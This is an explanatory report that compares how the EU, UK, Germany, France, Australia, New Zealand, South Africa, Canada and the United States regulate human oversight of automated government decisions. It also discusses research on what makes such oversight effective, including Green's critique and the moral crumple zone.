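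This restriction depends on the kind of data involved rather than how much judgment a claim requires, so it can protect the wrong claimant. If a late claim to Daniel's agency has the code "illness", the model uses health data, so the agency must meet one of these conditions before letting the machine refuse the claim. Daniel's code is "other", so the restriction probably doesn't apply to him, although his letter most needs a human reader.

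The general rules cover favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones, since the ICO counts approving a benefit as a legal effect. Applicants whose advances the British system approves automatically may therefore be entitled to the safeguards.

For the police, the Act covers only decisions with adverse effects. The police may withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid harming an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspect can therefore get a human review without knowing about the decision.

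The test for intelligence services is weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an officer could have stepped in but never looked at the case.

### What the ICO counts as meaningful involvement

For everyone except the intelligence services, the new law turns on whether human involvement is "meaningful". The Act does not define the word, though it requires organisations to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. Ministers may make regulations on what counts. The ICO's guidance, which was still a draft when updated on 31 March 2026, says that a person should:

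- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

A person has to review the decision before the organisation applies it. Designing the system does not count as review, because the designer knows nothing about the individual case. Entering data for the machine to assess does not count either. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the person was involved.

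These criteria apply to every decision, so the ICO does not accept occasional spot checks as meaningful involvement. If officials check a random 5% of refusals before sending the letters, the other 95% remain solely automated. Spot checks may still be the best way to find a fault in the model.

This is a problem for the cheapest arrangement in the earlier cost example, in which officials reviewed only the 2,000 least certain of 10,000 cases. Legally, the machine decides the other 8,000 alone. In Britain the agency would have to offer safeguards for those cases, and in the EU it would need a law authorising it to automate them. Without that law, officials would have to review all 8,000, which in the example would cost €160,000 and add 98 errors.

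Officials in the British advances system decide for themselves whether to refuse a request, which looks like a human decision under the criteria. But they never see the risk score, and someone who doesn't know that a model flagged the case can hardly use any training in the model's limits.

The ICO also says that a system makes no decision of its own when it applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. On this view, software that rejects every claim made after a fixed deadline might fall outside the rules. It is less clear whether the rules would cover a more complicated hand-written formula, such as the income averaging in Robodebt.

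### The AI Act and the ability to step in

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The Act would therefore cover a fraud model fitted to data, but it probably would not have covered Robodebt.

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, many of them in the public sector:

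- deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, and granting, reducing, withdrawing or reclaiming them
- deciding on admission to schools and universities, and assessing students
- prioritising emergency calls
- assessing evidence or the risk of offending in police work
- examining asylum, visa and residence applications
- helping judges to research and apply the law.

A listed system is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task or doesn't materially influence the decision, but one that profiles people is always high-risk. Tax is not on the list, so these duties may not apply to software that selects tax returns for inspection.

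Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

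In general, neither Article 14 of the EU AI Act nor Article 22 of the GDPR requires a person to decide each case. Suppose an agency buys a benefits system with clear explanations, an override function and a stop button, and assigns a trained official to watch it. The system refuses 400 claims in a day, and the official opens none of them. The design may meet Article 14, since the official could have reversed any refusal. But all 400 refusals are solely automated decisions, so the agency needs a law that meets the conditions of Article 22.

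An official might read every file and make every decision herself, with advice from a system that gives her no way to interpret its scores. Article 22 of the GDPR might not apply because she makes the decisions, but the system could still breach Article 14 of the AI Act because its design prevents effective oversight.

### Two people for a biometric match

The AI Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller is who they claim to be.

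Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both to confirm a match would let through only 4% of false matches but would reject 19% of true ones. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake, though, so a second reviewer would catch fewer false matches than this.

EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if the legislature considers it disproportionate. Since these are the main public uses of such systems, the exception could cover much of what the rule was meant to control. A separate provision, in force since February 2025, still bars the police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the basis of a live face recognition match.

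The AI Act's preamble states that a human must make the final decision in court cases. Judges use a preamble to interpret a law, but it doesn't create a duty by itself, and Article 14 requires only that people can oversee the system.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including the two-person rule, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a person in the EU who wants a human to look at an automated benefit decision has to rely on Article 22 and national law.

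## How do governments sort their decisions by discretion and impact?

Article 22 of the GDPR lets a legislature authorise fully automated decisions, but gives little guidance on which decisions to automate. Some governments consider whether the law leaves an official any judgment. Others consider how much harm a decision could do and how easily it could be reversed. The two tests often give different results, because a decision that requires no judgment can still leave someone without an income.

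### Germany's limit on automating discretion

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by machine if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of judgment". Discretion means a choice between lawful outcomes, such as whether to order the demolition of an illegal building. A margin of judgment exists where courts largely defer to the authority's assessment, as they do with exam marks.

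The exclusion covers fewer decisions than it seems to, because German courts normally check an authority's reading of an open standard in full, so most open standards give the authority no margin of judgment. A German court might therefore treat Daniel's "good cause" as a question with one right answer, and section 35a would then not clearly stop a machine from answering it.

Even so, the section leaves little for machine learning to do. If a rule settles the outcome, a programmer can usually code that rule, as with online car registration, which Germany has automated. A fitted model might still help to read a scanned document, but the authority would rarely need one to reach the decision.

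Under section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, an authority may automate a benefit decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. It must also consider relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automated process would miss. The tax code provides for this with a free-text box on the tax return, and an official must look at anything a taxpayer writes there. Daniel could have used such a box to get his letter read, even though the model had coded his excuse as "other". But anyone can write in the box, so officials may have to read many notes that don't affect the decision.

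### France's rule against self-revising algorithms

In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, upheld a law that let public bodies make more individual decisions by algorithm alone. In decision 2018-765 DC, it reasoned that the algorithm would apply only rules and criteria that the agency had set in advance. The agency must also control the algorithm and its changes well enough to give the person a detailed, intelligible explanation of how the algorithm handled their case. An algorithm therefore cannot be the sole basis for a decision if it can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

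The Council also relied on safeguards in the law. An agency may not decide by algorithm alone if the processing uses sensitive data, such as health data, or if secrecy prevents the agency from disclosing how the algorithm works. When someone asks the agency to reconsider a decision, the agency may not rely solely on the algorithm again.

The ruling restricts the kind of program an agency can use, while section 35a restricts the kind of decision. As under the EU ruling on air passengers, a model that cannot revise itself might still fail because nobody can explain its output. An open standard might pass more easily if the agency first turned it into a list of fixed criteria. Australia has now enacted a law based on that idea.

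### Australia's "evaluative determinations"

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support such as personal care and equipment for people with permanent disabilities. A bill to reform it became law on 20 August 2026, and abilityNEWS (2026) reported that its first provisions would start a week later. The law lets the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme use computer programs to make "evaluative determinations". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), written in July, explains that the term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim is in order. The Senate made further changes in August, but none of those listed in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS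 for Future Generations)* (2026) concerns automation.

The programs cannot weigh a case freely, even though the arrangement looks like the opposite of section 35a. The chief executive must first publish a procedure that lists particular circumstances and the outcome that always follows from each. In the department's illustration, circumstances A to D always lead to "yes" and E to H always lead to "no". A case that fits none of them goes to a person. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a program to detect. For example, a program might approve equipment if it costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the participant's plan. The department argues that truly discretionary cases will therefore stay with people.

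If Daniel's agency used this method and listed only illness and bereavement as good excuses, his claim would go to an official, who might accept it. But if the procedure also refused every claim more than six weeks late, the program would reject his seven-week-late claim before anyone read his letter. His chance of a human decision depends on how many grounds for automatic refusal the agency includes.

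The department automates mainly because of the volume of claims. The scheme's agency processes more than 660,000 payment claims a day, many of them already with the help of computers. Spending one minute on each would take 11,000 hours a day, the work of nearly 1,500 people. The department also expects automation to make decisions faster and more consistent.

Critics accept that simple checks can be automated but object to automating discretion. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, count 46 provisions in Australian law that by 2024 let computers make decisions, and know of no earlier provision that expressly covered discretionary decisions. They would let a machine exercise discretion only when this clearly benefits the person. They also pointed out in May that all the government's examples involved rejecting claims. The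 July memorandum partly answers this by including the approval of low-cost equipment, but the planned uses still include rejecting claims that would exceed a participant's budget. People with Disability Australia's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) went further, proposing to prohibit automated decision-making.

The critics' most practical objection is about correcting mistakes. If a program gets a decision wrong, the chief executive may substitute a better one, but may not delegate this power to staff. If programs decided all 660,000 claims and got one in a thousand wrong, one person would have 660 mistakes a day to correct. Brennan and colleagues warn of backlogs, and add that the chief executive does not have to consider every request.

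The department says keeping the power with the chief executive makes the chief executive responsible, and that people keep their existing rights of review. That is a reasonable answer where someone can already ask another official or a tribunal to decide the case afresh. The bill did not create this right where it didn't already exist, so people without it would depend on the complaints process and the chief executive. The department also concedes that a decision stays valid even if the chief executive failed to take reasonable steps to ensure the program operated lawfully. It says doubts about validity could disrupt payments to large numbers of people. People can still ask a court to review a decision on other grounds.

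The law currently lists only four provisions, which mainly concern payments and the grouping of supports within a plan. The department says it left out provisions where it did not yet know how automation would work. But the minister can add any other provision of the scheme's legislation unless parliament vetoes the addition. Brennan and colleagues say this could in theory lead to total automation of the scheme. The department is already considering whether programs could check an applicant's age and residence.

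The government also promised openness about automation. The agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and someone independent of the agency will review the reforms in 2029, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Other agencies have a poor record of disclosure. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that only four of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so. In July, the government asked the attorney-general to develop a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies, so the disability scheme received its powers before the general rules existed.

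### New Zealand's benefit decisions

New Zealand's government made a similar change with much less debate. Parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill under urgency in late May 2026. The bill received assent on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament's page *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026* (2026). The wider powers took effect on 1 July.

Louise Upston, the social development minister, said in the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) that her ministry makes millions of decisions a year, many of them straightforward. Automating these would reduce delays and errors and give case managers more time with clients. She said the ministry would automate only decisions that "do not require discretion". *Modernising our processes*, from Work and Income, the service that pays benefits, gives the example of renewing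 an unemployment benefit when the claimant meets all the criteria.

The minister's description is close to the German test, but the power itself is broader. The ministry may approve a system to make "any decision" under specified provisions, "with appropriate safeguards", as quoted in 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). That wording does not exclude discretionary decisions, so a later minister could abandon the promise without changing the wording, whereas a German authority would need a new law to get around section 35a.

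In *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*, Menéndez March (2026) objected on behalf of the Green Party that a computer cannot judge whether the rules fit the situation of someone in poverty. He cited Australia's Robodebt scheme, whose averaging rule was unlawful but took no discretion to apply once officials had adopted it. Limiting machines to "straightforward" decisions would not by itself have prevented the harm Robodebt caused.

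CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) also criticises the process, noting that the public had no chance to make submissions. The Human Rights Commission warned that skipping the committee stage had removed a critical test of the safeguards. CCS Disability Action adds that the government expects to pay out NZ$55 million less in benefits over four years. That figure alone doesn't show that people will lose money they are entitled to, since more accurate records would also prevent overpayments. The ministry would need to check a sample of stopped and reduced benefits to find out which explanation is right.

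### Automated vetting in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows how a decision without discretion can go wrong. The grant, R370 a month when the case was decided, is for adults with almost no income. People had to apply online. The social security agency's system then compared their details with government databases, such as tax and unemployment insurance records, and checked their bank accounts. It refused people who had received more than R624 in the month.

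Checking whether a number exceeds 624 takes no judgment, but the number may measure the wrong thing. Suppose a woman with no job receives R700 from her sister to help pay for a funeral. The system counts the money as income and refuses the grant. An outdated employment record can also lead to a refusal.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a research group, and the campaign #PayTheGrants challenged these rules in court. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour. It found it unlawful to accept only online applications, to rely on database and bank checks, and to define income so broadly that it included such gifts. It also objected that people could not submit new evidence when they appealed. The government sought to appeal the ruling, so it may not be final.

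Under the discretion test, this grant looks ideal for automation. An official applying the same R624 limit to the same bank statement would not have helped the woman either. She needed a different definition of income and a way to explain the payment to someone who could act on it. The ruling dealt with both problems but did not require a person to make the initial decision.

### Canada's four levels

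Canada's federal government sorts systems by the harm their decisions could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment, including programs with hand-written rules, so it would apply to a system like South Africa's. Before using a system, an agency must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels. The government amended the directive in June 2025 but kept the levels. The table gives the requirements as worded in 2024.

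| Level | Likely impact | How long it lasts | Who may decide | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Brief and reversible | Machine alone | No special approval |
| II | Moderate | Short-term and probably reversible | Machine alone | No special approval |
| III | High | Ongoing and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision | The department's top official |
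| IV | Very high | Permanent and irreversible | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The level also determines the other safeguards. A level I system needs no outside review, while a level IV system needs either a review by at least two experts or a peer-reviewed publication of its specifications. At the higher levels, the agency must also explain each refusal to the person affected.

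The descriptions pair serious harm with lasting harm, so some decisions are hard to classify. For example, an agency that wrongly stops a benefit can restore the payments later, but it cannot restore a home the claimant lost while waiting.

The questionnaire settles such cases by adding up points. Some of its about 100 questions cover risks, such as how long the effects last and how vulnerable the clients are, and others cover safeguards, such as consultation and data quality. The agency's share of the possible risk points determines the level, with a new level at roughly every quarter of the scale. If the agency earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, the tool reduces its risk score by 15%.

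Suppose a benefits system scores 56% for risk, which puts it at level III. Strong performance on other safeguards would bring the score below 50% and the system into level II, where a person no longer has to make each decision. This is reasonable if those safeguards prevent the mistakes an official would have caught. But one of them, consultation before launch, will not provide the system with facts about individual cases, such as the information about Daniel's neighbour.

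Adding up points also allows low scores for, say, software complexity to offset a high score for severe effects on people. And because the level applies to the whole system, the agency treats a claimant with savings the same as one who needs the money for rent. But the agency has to publish its answers, so outsiders can dispute them before the system has refused anyone.

### "High-impact" AI in the United States

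Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, set the American federal government's rules for AI in the memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025). It uses two categories instead of Canada's four levels. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for instance, someone's rights, safety or access to important services.

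Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, including deciding who gets critical benefits, detecting benefit fraud and assessing the risk that defendants will miss court. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing, for example by showing that officials give the output little weight. Having an official sign the decision is not enough to rebut it, because AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Article 22, by contrast, does not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement.

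An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. It must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". The memorandum doesn't require a person to make the decision. Vought gives the example of a safety mechanism that has to act at once to prevent harm and so can't wait for someone's approval. People affected by a decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". A benefits agency could therefore comply by having a machine refuse claims and officials hear the appeals.

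Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place or stop using the AI. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive any practice after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency with a long backlog might argue that human review is such an impediment. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must recertify the waiver every year and must report it to the budget office within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as the law and government policy allow. Small, short pilots are exempt from the practices if the officer approves the pilots.

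The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not rely on it alone to demand a human review. It also excludes programs that follow only hand-written rules, so it would not cover South Africa's R624 limit or Robodebt's averaging.

### One disability claim in six countries

Leila, an invented claimant, applies for a disability benefit. To qualify, she must have lived in the country for three years and have a condition that severely limits her daily life. In the first case, a program with a hand-written rule refuses her because official records show only two years of residence. In the second, she meets the residence rule, but a fitted model uses her medical records to predict that her condition isn't severe enough. The table shows whether each country's rules would let the machine refuse her on its own, setting aside other laws on disability benefits.

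| Country | Too few years of residence | Condition not severe enough |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, unless something in the case calls for an official | Probably not, since someone has to assess her condition |
| France | Yes, if the agency can explain the rule and the program uses no health data | No, because the model uses health data |
| Australia | Not unless the minister adds the provision | Not unless the minister adds it and the published criteria cover her case |
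| New Zealand | Yes, if the law specifies the provision and the ministry approves the system | Not according to the minister's promise, though the wording is broader |
| Canada | Only if the system is at level I or II | Only if the system is at level I or II |
| United States | Yes, because M-25-21 does not cover hand-written rules | Yes, with oversight and, when appropriate, a human review |

In the Australian row, Leila's claim is an application to join the disability scheme, which computer programs are not currently allowed to decide. If she had already joined and sent in a bill over her budget, a program could reject it.

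The reason for the refusal matters in Germany, France and New Zealand. Residence looks like a simple fact, so a machine may usually check it, while assessing the severity of a condition requires judgment or health data. The reason matters less in Canada, because Leila loses the same income either way. The answer there depends on whether the agency rates that loss in its questionnaire as moderate and reversible or as high and ongoing. An agency could argue for level II, since Leila can appeal and receive back payments, but the case for level III is stronger if she has nothing to live on while she waits.

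The United States has the most permissive rules for the harder question. A model could decide that Leila's condition is not severe enough, and a person might look at her file only if she asked. On the easier question, M-25-21 gives her no protection, even if the residence record is wrong.

If that record omits a year because she changed her name, the discretion test does not protect her either, because comparing two years with three takes no judgment. Germany's social code comes closest to solving this because it requires the authority to consider relevant facts she supplies, but she first has to know that the record is wrong. If the agency checks residence first, the machine may refuse her before any official sees her medical evidence.

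## What must a supervisor have for the supervision to count?

Even if the law gives Leila a human reviewer, the review will help her only if the reviewer can find out that the residence record is wrong and has the power to correct it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what such a reviewer needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this reliably only under four conditions:

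- Causal power: the reviewer can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the case, the system and her options to see what is wrong and what would put it right.
- Self-control: she can choose an action and carry it out. She can't if she is exhausted, or if the work is so dull that her mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, and gives proper weight to other people's interests as she does so.

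Leila's reviewer might have the power to pay her but no access to the register of name changes, and would then confirm the refusal in good faith. Another reviewer might have access to the register but not check it, because his manager counts only the cases he closes. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where one person has to find the best candidates and check that the system treats candidates fairly.

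Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions may make them more careful, but if they have to file a report after every override, they may let a doubtful output stand to avoid the extra work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work would encourage reviewers to have the right intentions, though it acknowledges that job design can't stop someone who means harm.

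The conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues don't say how much of each is enough, which makes them hard to apply in advance. The weaker bail judges had full power to override the tool, had extra facts about each defendant, and presumably meant well, yet they made worse decisions than the tool did. They arguably lacked epistemic access because they didn't know which facts mattered, but nobody could have known that without measuring their results.

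### No authority: aged care in Australia

A condition is easier to recognise when it is missing altogether. In November 2025 Australia launched Support at Home, which pays for care so that older people can avoid moving into a nursing home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the person's funding level, and another sets their priority in the queue. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the tool as rules-based, so it is apparently not a fitted model, but an assessor who disagreed with a fitted model could be in the same position.

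According to an internal email from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), officials called assessment delegates formally decide the level of funding, but must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules. They therefore can't replace the algorithm's answer with their own. Sterz and colleagues would call this a "pseudo-option", a choice that only seems to make a difference. Assessors still help to plan the person's care, within the limits the algorithm sets. An assessor who thinks the result is wrong may be tempted to go back and exaggerate the answers, which would make the agency's records less reliable.

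Aged Care Guide reports 989 requests for review under the new system, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them. It upheld 92 decisions and changed 132, while 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing. Of the 224 decisions it upheld or changed, it changed 59%. This is not the tool's error rate, because people who are content with a decision don't ask for a review.

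In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry, which the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) welcomed. His report of 26 October found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports one family's complaint that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) notes that the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or establish how often they were wrong. The department cited 22,000 trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 later assessments, but the Ombudsman replied that the trials used earlier versions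 of the tool and took place under earlier legislation.

He made ten recommendations, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. One was to let delegates substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a process for assessors to refer complex cases upwards. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to start in January 2027, and has promised an independent review of the algorithms in the first half of that year. In late November 2026 a Senate committee called on the government to change the law immediately to allow overrides, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

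The department has a reasonable argument for limiting overrides. Funding is scarce, and the department says a standard method shares the money consistently and fairly. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June, so a generous assessor could push one person ahead of others who need care just as much. This is a reason to require evidence for each override and to audit assessors who make many of them, but it doesn't justify making an assessor confirm a result she can show is wrong.

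Authority alone would not make assessors good supervisors. The Ombudsman found that the department had not checked whether all of them had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. The EDPS warns that people with the formal power to override a system may hold back for fear of the consequences if the system turns out to be right.

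### No reasons: the Dutch childcare benefits affair

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a self-learning model to pick out childcare benefit applications that might be wrong or fraudulent. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores. According to a 2021 report by Amnesty International, the authority didn't tell these officials why the model had given an application a high score. One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

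An official in this position knows that something is supposed to be wrong with the file, but not what. If she finds a missing signature, she may think it is what the model detected. If she finds nothing, she can't tell whether the score was wrong or she missed something. She also can't discount a score that is high only because the applicant is foreign.

The model was one of several causes of the affair. The authority also investigated whole groups of parents together and demanded full repayment over small mistakes, which left many families with debts of tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

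The Dutch official had to judge a flagged case without knowing why the model had flagged it. British officials who handle benefit advances don't see the model's reasons either, but they also don't know which cases it flagged, so an official who finds nothing wrong can pay. An agency can defend hiding both the flag and the reasons, or showing both, but showing only the flag encourages the official to look for guilt.

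The Dutch officials could not report that the model was using nationality, because the authority kept the model's reasons from them. Knowing the reasons would not necessarily have saved the parents. Explanations have had mixed results in experiments, and an official who saw "not a Dutch citizen" on the screen might have treated it as grounds for suspicion.

### No time: profiling the unemployed in Poland

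In 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Software calculated each person's profile from 24 pieces of information, some of which a clerk collected in an interview. The clerk could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, found that clerks did so in 0.58% of cases. Clerks said they lacked time to consider each case, feared their supervisors' reaction and believed the software was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against parts of the scheme in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year.

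Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as a threat to a reviewer's knowledge and, in extreme cases, to her power to act, though time is not one of the four conditions. *Humans in the Loop*, by LOTI, an organisation that helps London councils use technology, also lists time limits, financial pressure and performance targets among the things that could make oversight impossible.

An agency can check for this problem before it hires anyone:

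minutes available per case = reviewers × minutes each spends reviewing ÷ cases

Suppose four reviewers share 1,200 flagged claims a week, and each has 30 hours to work on them. Together they have 7,200 minutes, or six minutes per claim. If it takes eight minutes to read a file, they can't finish reading them all. If one claim in four also needs a 20-minute phone call, the average rises to 13 minutes, and the agency needs nine reviewers. Four can properly review only about 550 claims a week, and would have to review claims badly to get through all 1,200. Telling them to be more careful would only increase the backlog.

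### Testing the reviewers

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have enough time, so an agency has to test whether they catch them. The Polish override rate alone doesn't show what share of errors clerks caught, because that also depends on how often the software was wrong. If 5% of profiles were wrong, clerks corrected at most 12% of the errors, even if every change they made was right. If only 1% were wrong, they could have corrected 58%.

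In the notation of the cost rule, where e is the machine's error rate, c the share of errors a reviewer corrects and f the share of correct decisions she spoils:

override rate = ec + (1 − e)f

A manager can't tell from the override rate alone whether a reviewer is improving decisions. Suppose two reviewers each check the same 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. The first corrects 30 errors and changes 19 correct decisions to wrong ones, while the second corrects 10 and changes 39 to wrong ones. Both override 4.9% of the decisions, but the second makes them worse overall. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as automated if people agree with the machine too often, a rule that would treat these two reviewers alike.

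To learn e, the agency has to investigate a random sample of cases thoroughly, whatever the machine and the reviewer decided. To learn c with less work, it can plant errors, as airports do when they add images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. The agency copies old cases whose answers it knows, gives them wrong outputs and mixes them into the reviewer's queue. No claimant is at risk, because the cases are already closed. The agency can estimate f by also adding old cases with correct outputs.

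If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her estimated detection rate is 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Testing ten reviewers would give a much firmer figure for the team. The planted errors must resemble the machine's real ones, because catching an absurd score doesn't show that a reviewer would catch a plausible one. They should also be rare enough that reviewers don't start to expect them. Planted errors may also help train reviewers. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people get better at spotting a system's mistakes after being shown some.

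A reviewer who sees a high score first tends to notice the facts that fit it. Experiments suggest that people predict better if they judge the case before they see the machine's answer, and the same procedure can show why a reviewer fails. Suppose a tester plants wrong machine answers in 40 cases, and the reviewer records her own answer to each case before she sees the machine's and makes a final decision. Her own answer is right in 28 cases, but she keeps it in only 16 of them. She deferred to the machine in the other 12, and she was wrong on her own in the remaining 12 of the 40. More training in benefit rules might help with the cases she got wrong on her own, while she may need a manager who doesn't punish overrides to stop deferring in the cases she got right.

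These tests work only where the agency can establish the right answer. For an open question, such as whether Daniel had good cause for his late claim, the agency would have to compare the reviewer's answer with those of a panel of experienced officials, who might disagree with each other.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Few governments require agencies to test how well people and an algorithm work together before using the algorithm. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts about human oversight of government algorithms, and none requires such a test. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

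He argues that all three kinds of rule fail. An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Discretion does not help if officials use it badly. London police, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Rules that require meaningful input don't define it, and the measures they recommend, such as explanations, have performed poorly in experiments.

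Green's second objection, which would apply even if reviewers were good at their job, is that oversight rules make unjust or unreliable systems look acceptable, so agencies adopt systems they should have rejected. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use the score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, telling judges to use discretion doesn't make it accurate.

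In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They advise anyone who sees the phrase to ask what effect the human has and whether there is any evidence of that effect.

Green would make agencies justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection. The more discretion a decision needs, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency would also have to show that the oversight works, first in experiments with ordinary people and then in experiments with the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires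 city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

### The moral crumple zone

Oversight rules can also shift blame. In work published in 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when such a system fails, despite having little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

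Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who said the investigation had failed, not the technology. The detective and commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated properly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

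The four conditions help separate fair from unfair blame. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. The detective could have checked the match against other evidence, so he deserves some of the blame. An Australian assessor who has to pass on a result she thinks is wrong deserves no blame for that result. People in her position may sense this. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than participants who had one.

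### Replies to Green

Sterz and colleagues accept much of Green's evidence but consider the research mixed because operators have caught machine errors in some studies. Green himself mentions one example, Allegheny's call workers. Many of the failures he cites come from experiments in which people, unlike those workers, couldn't look up facts the machine lacked.

Public approval has limits too. Benefit claimants are a minority, and a council may approve a harsh system that most voters will never be subject to. Amsterdam tried Smart Check on real applicants over the objections of its council of benefit recipients. Approval based on the model's earlier tests would not have prevented the new bias that appeared in the trial. Green does ask agencies to keep monitoring a system after launch, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

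Green also says that if an algorithm ignores something important, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. That works for a factor somebody has thought of, but it doesn't help Daniel, whose promise to his neighbour nobody would have thought to include. Green would probably answer that a decision like Daniel's needs so much discretion that a person should have been making it from the start.

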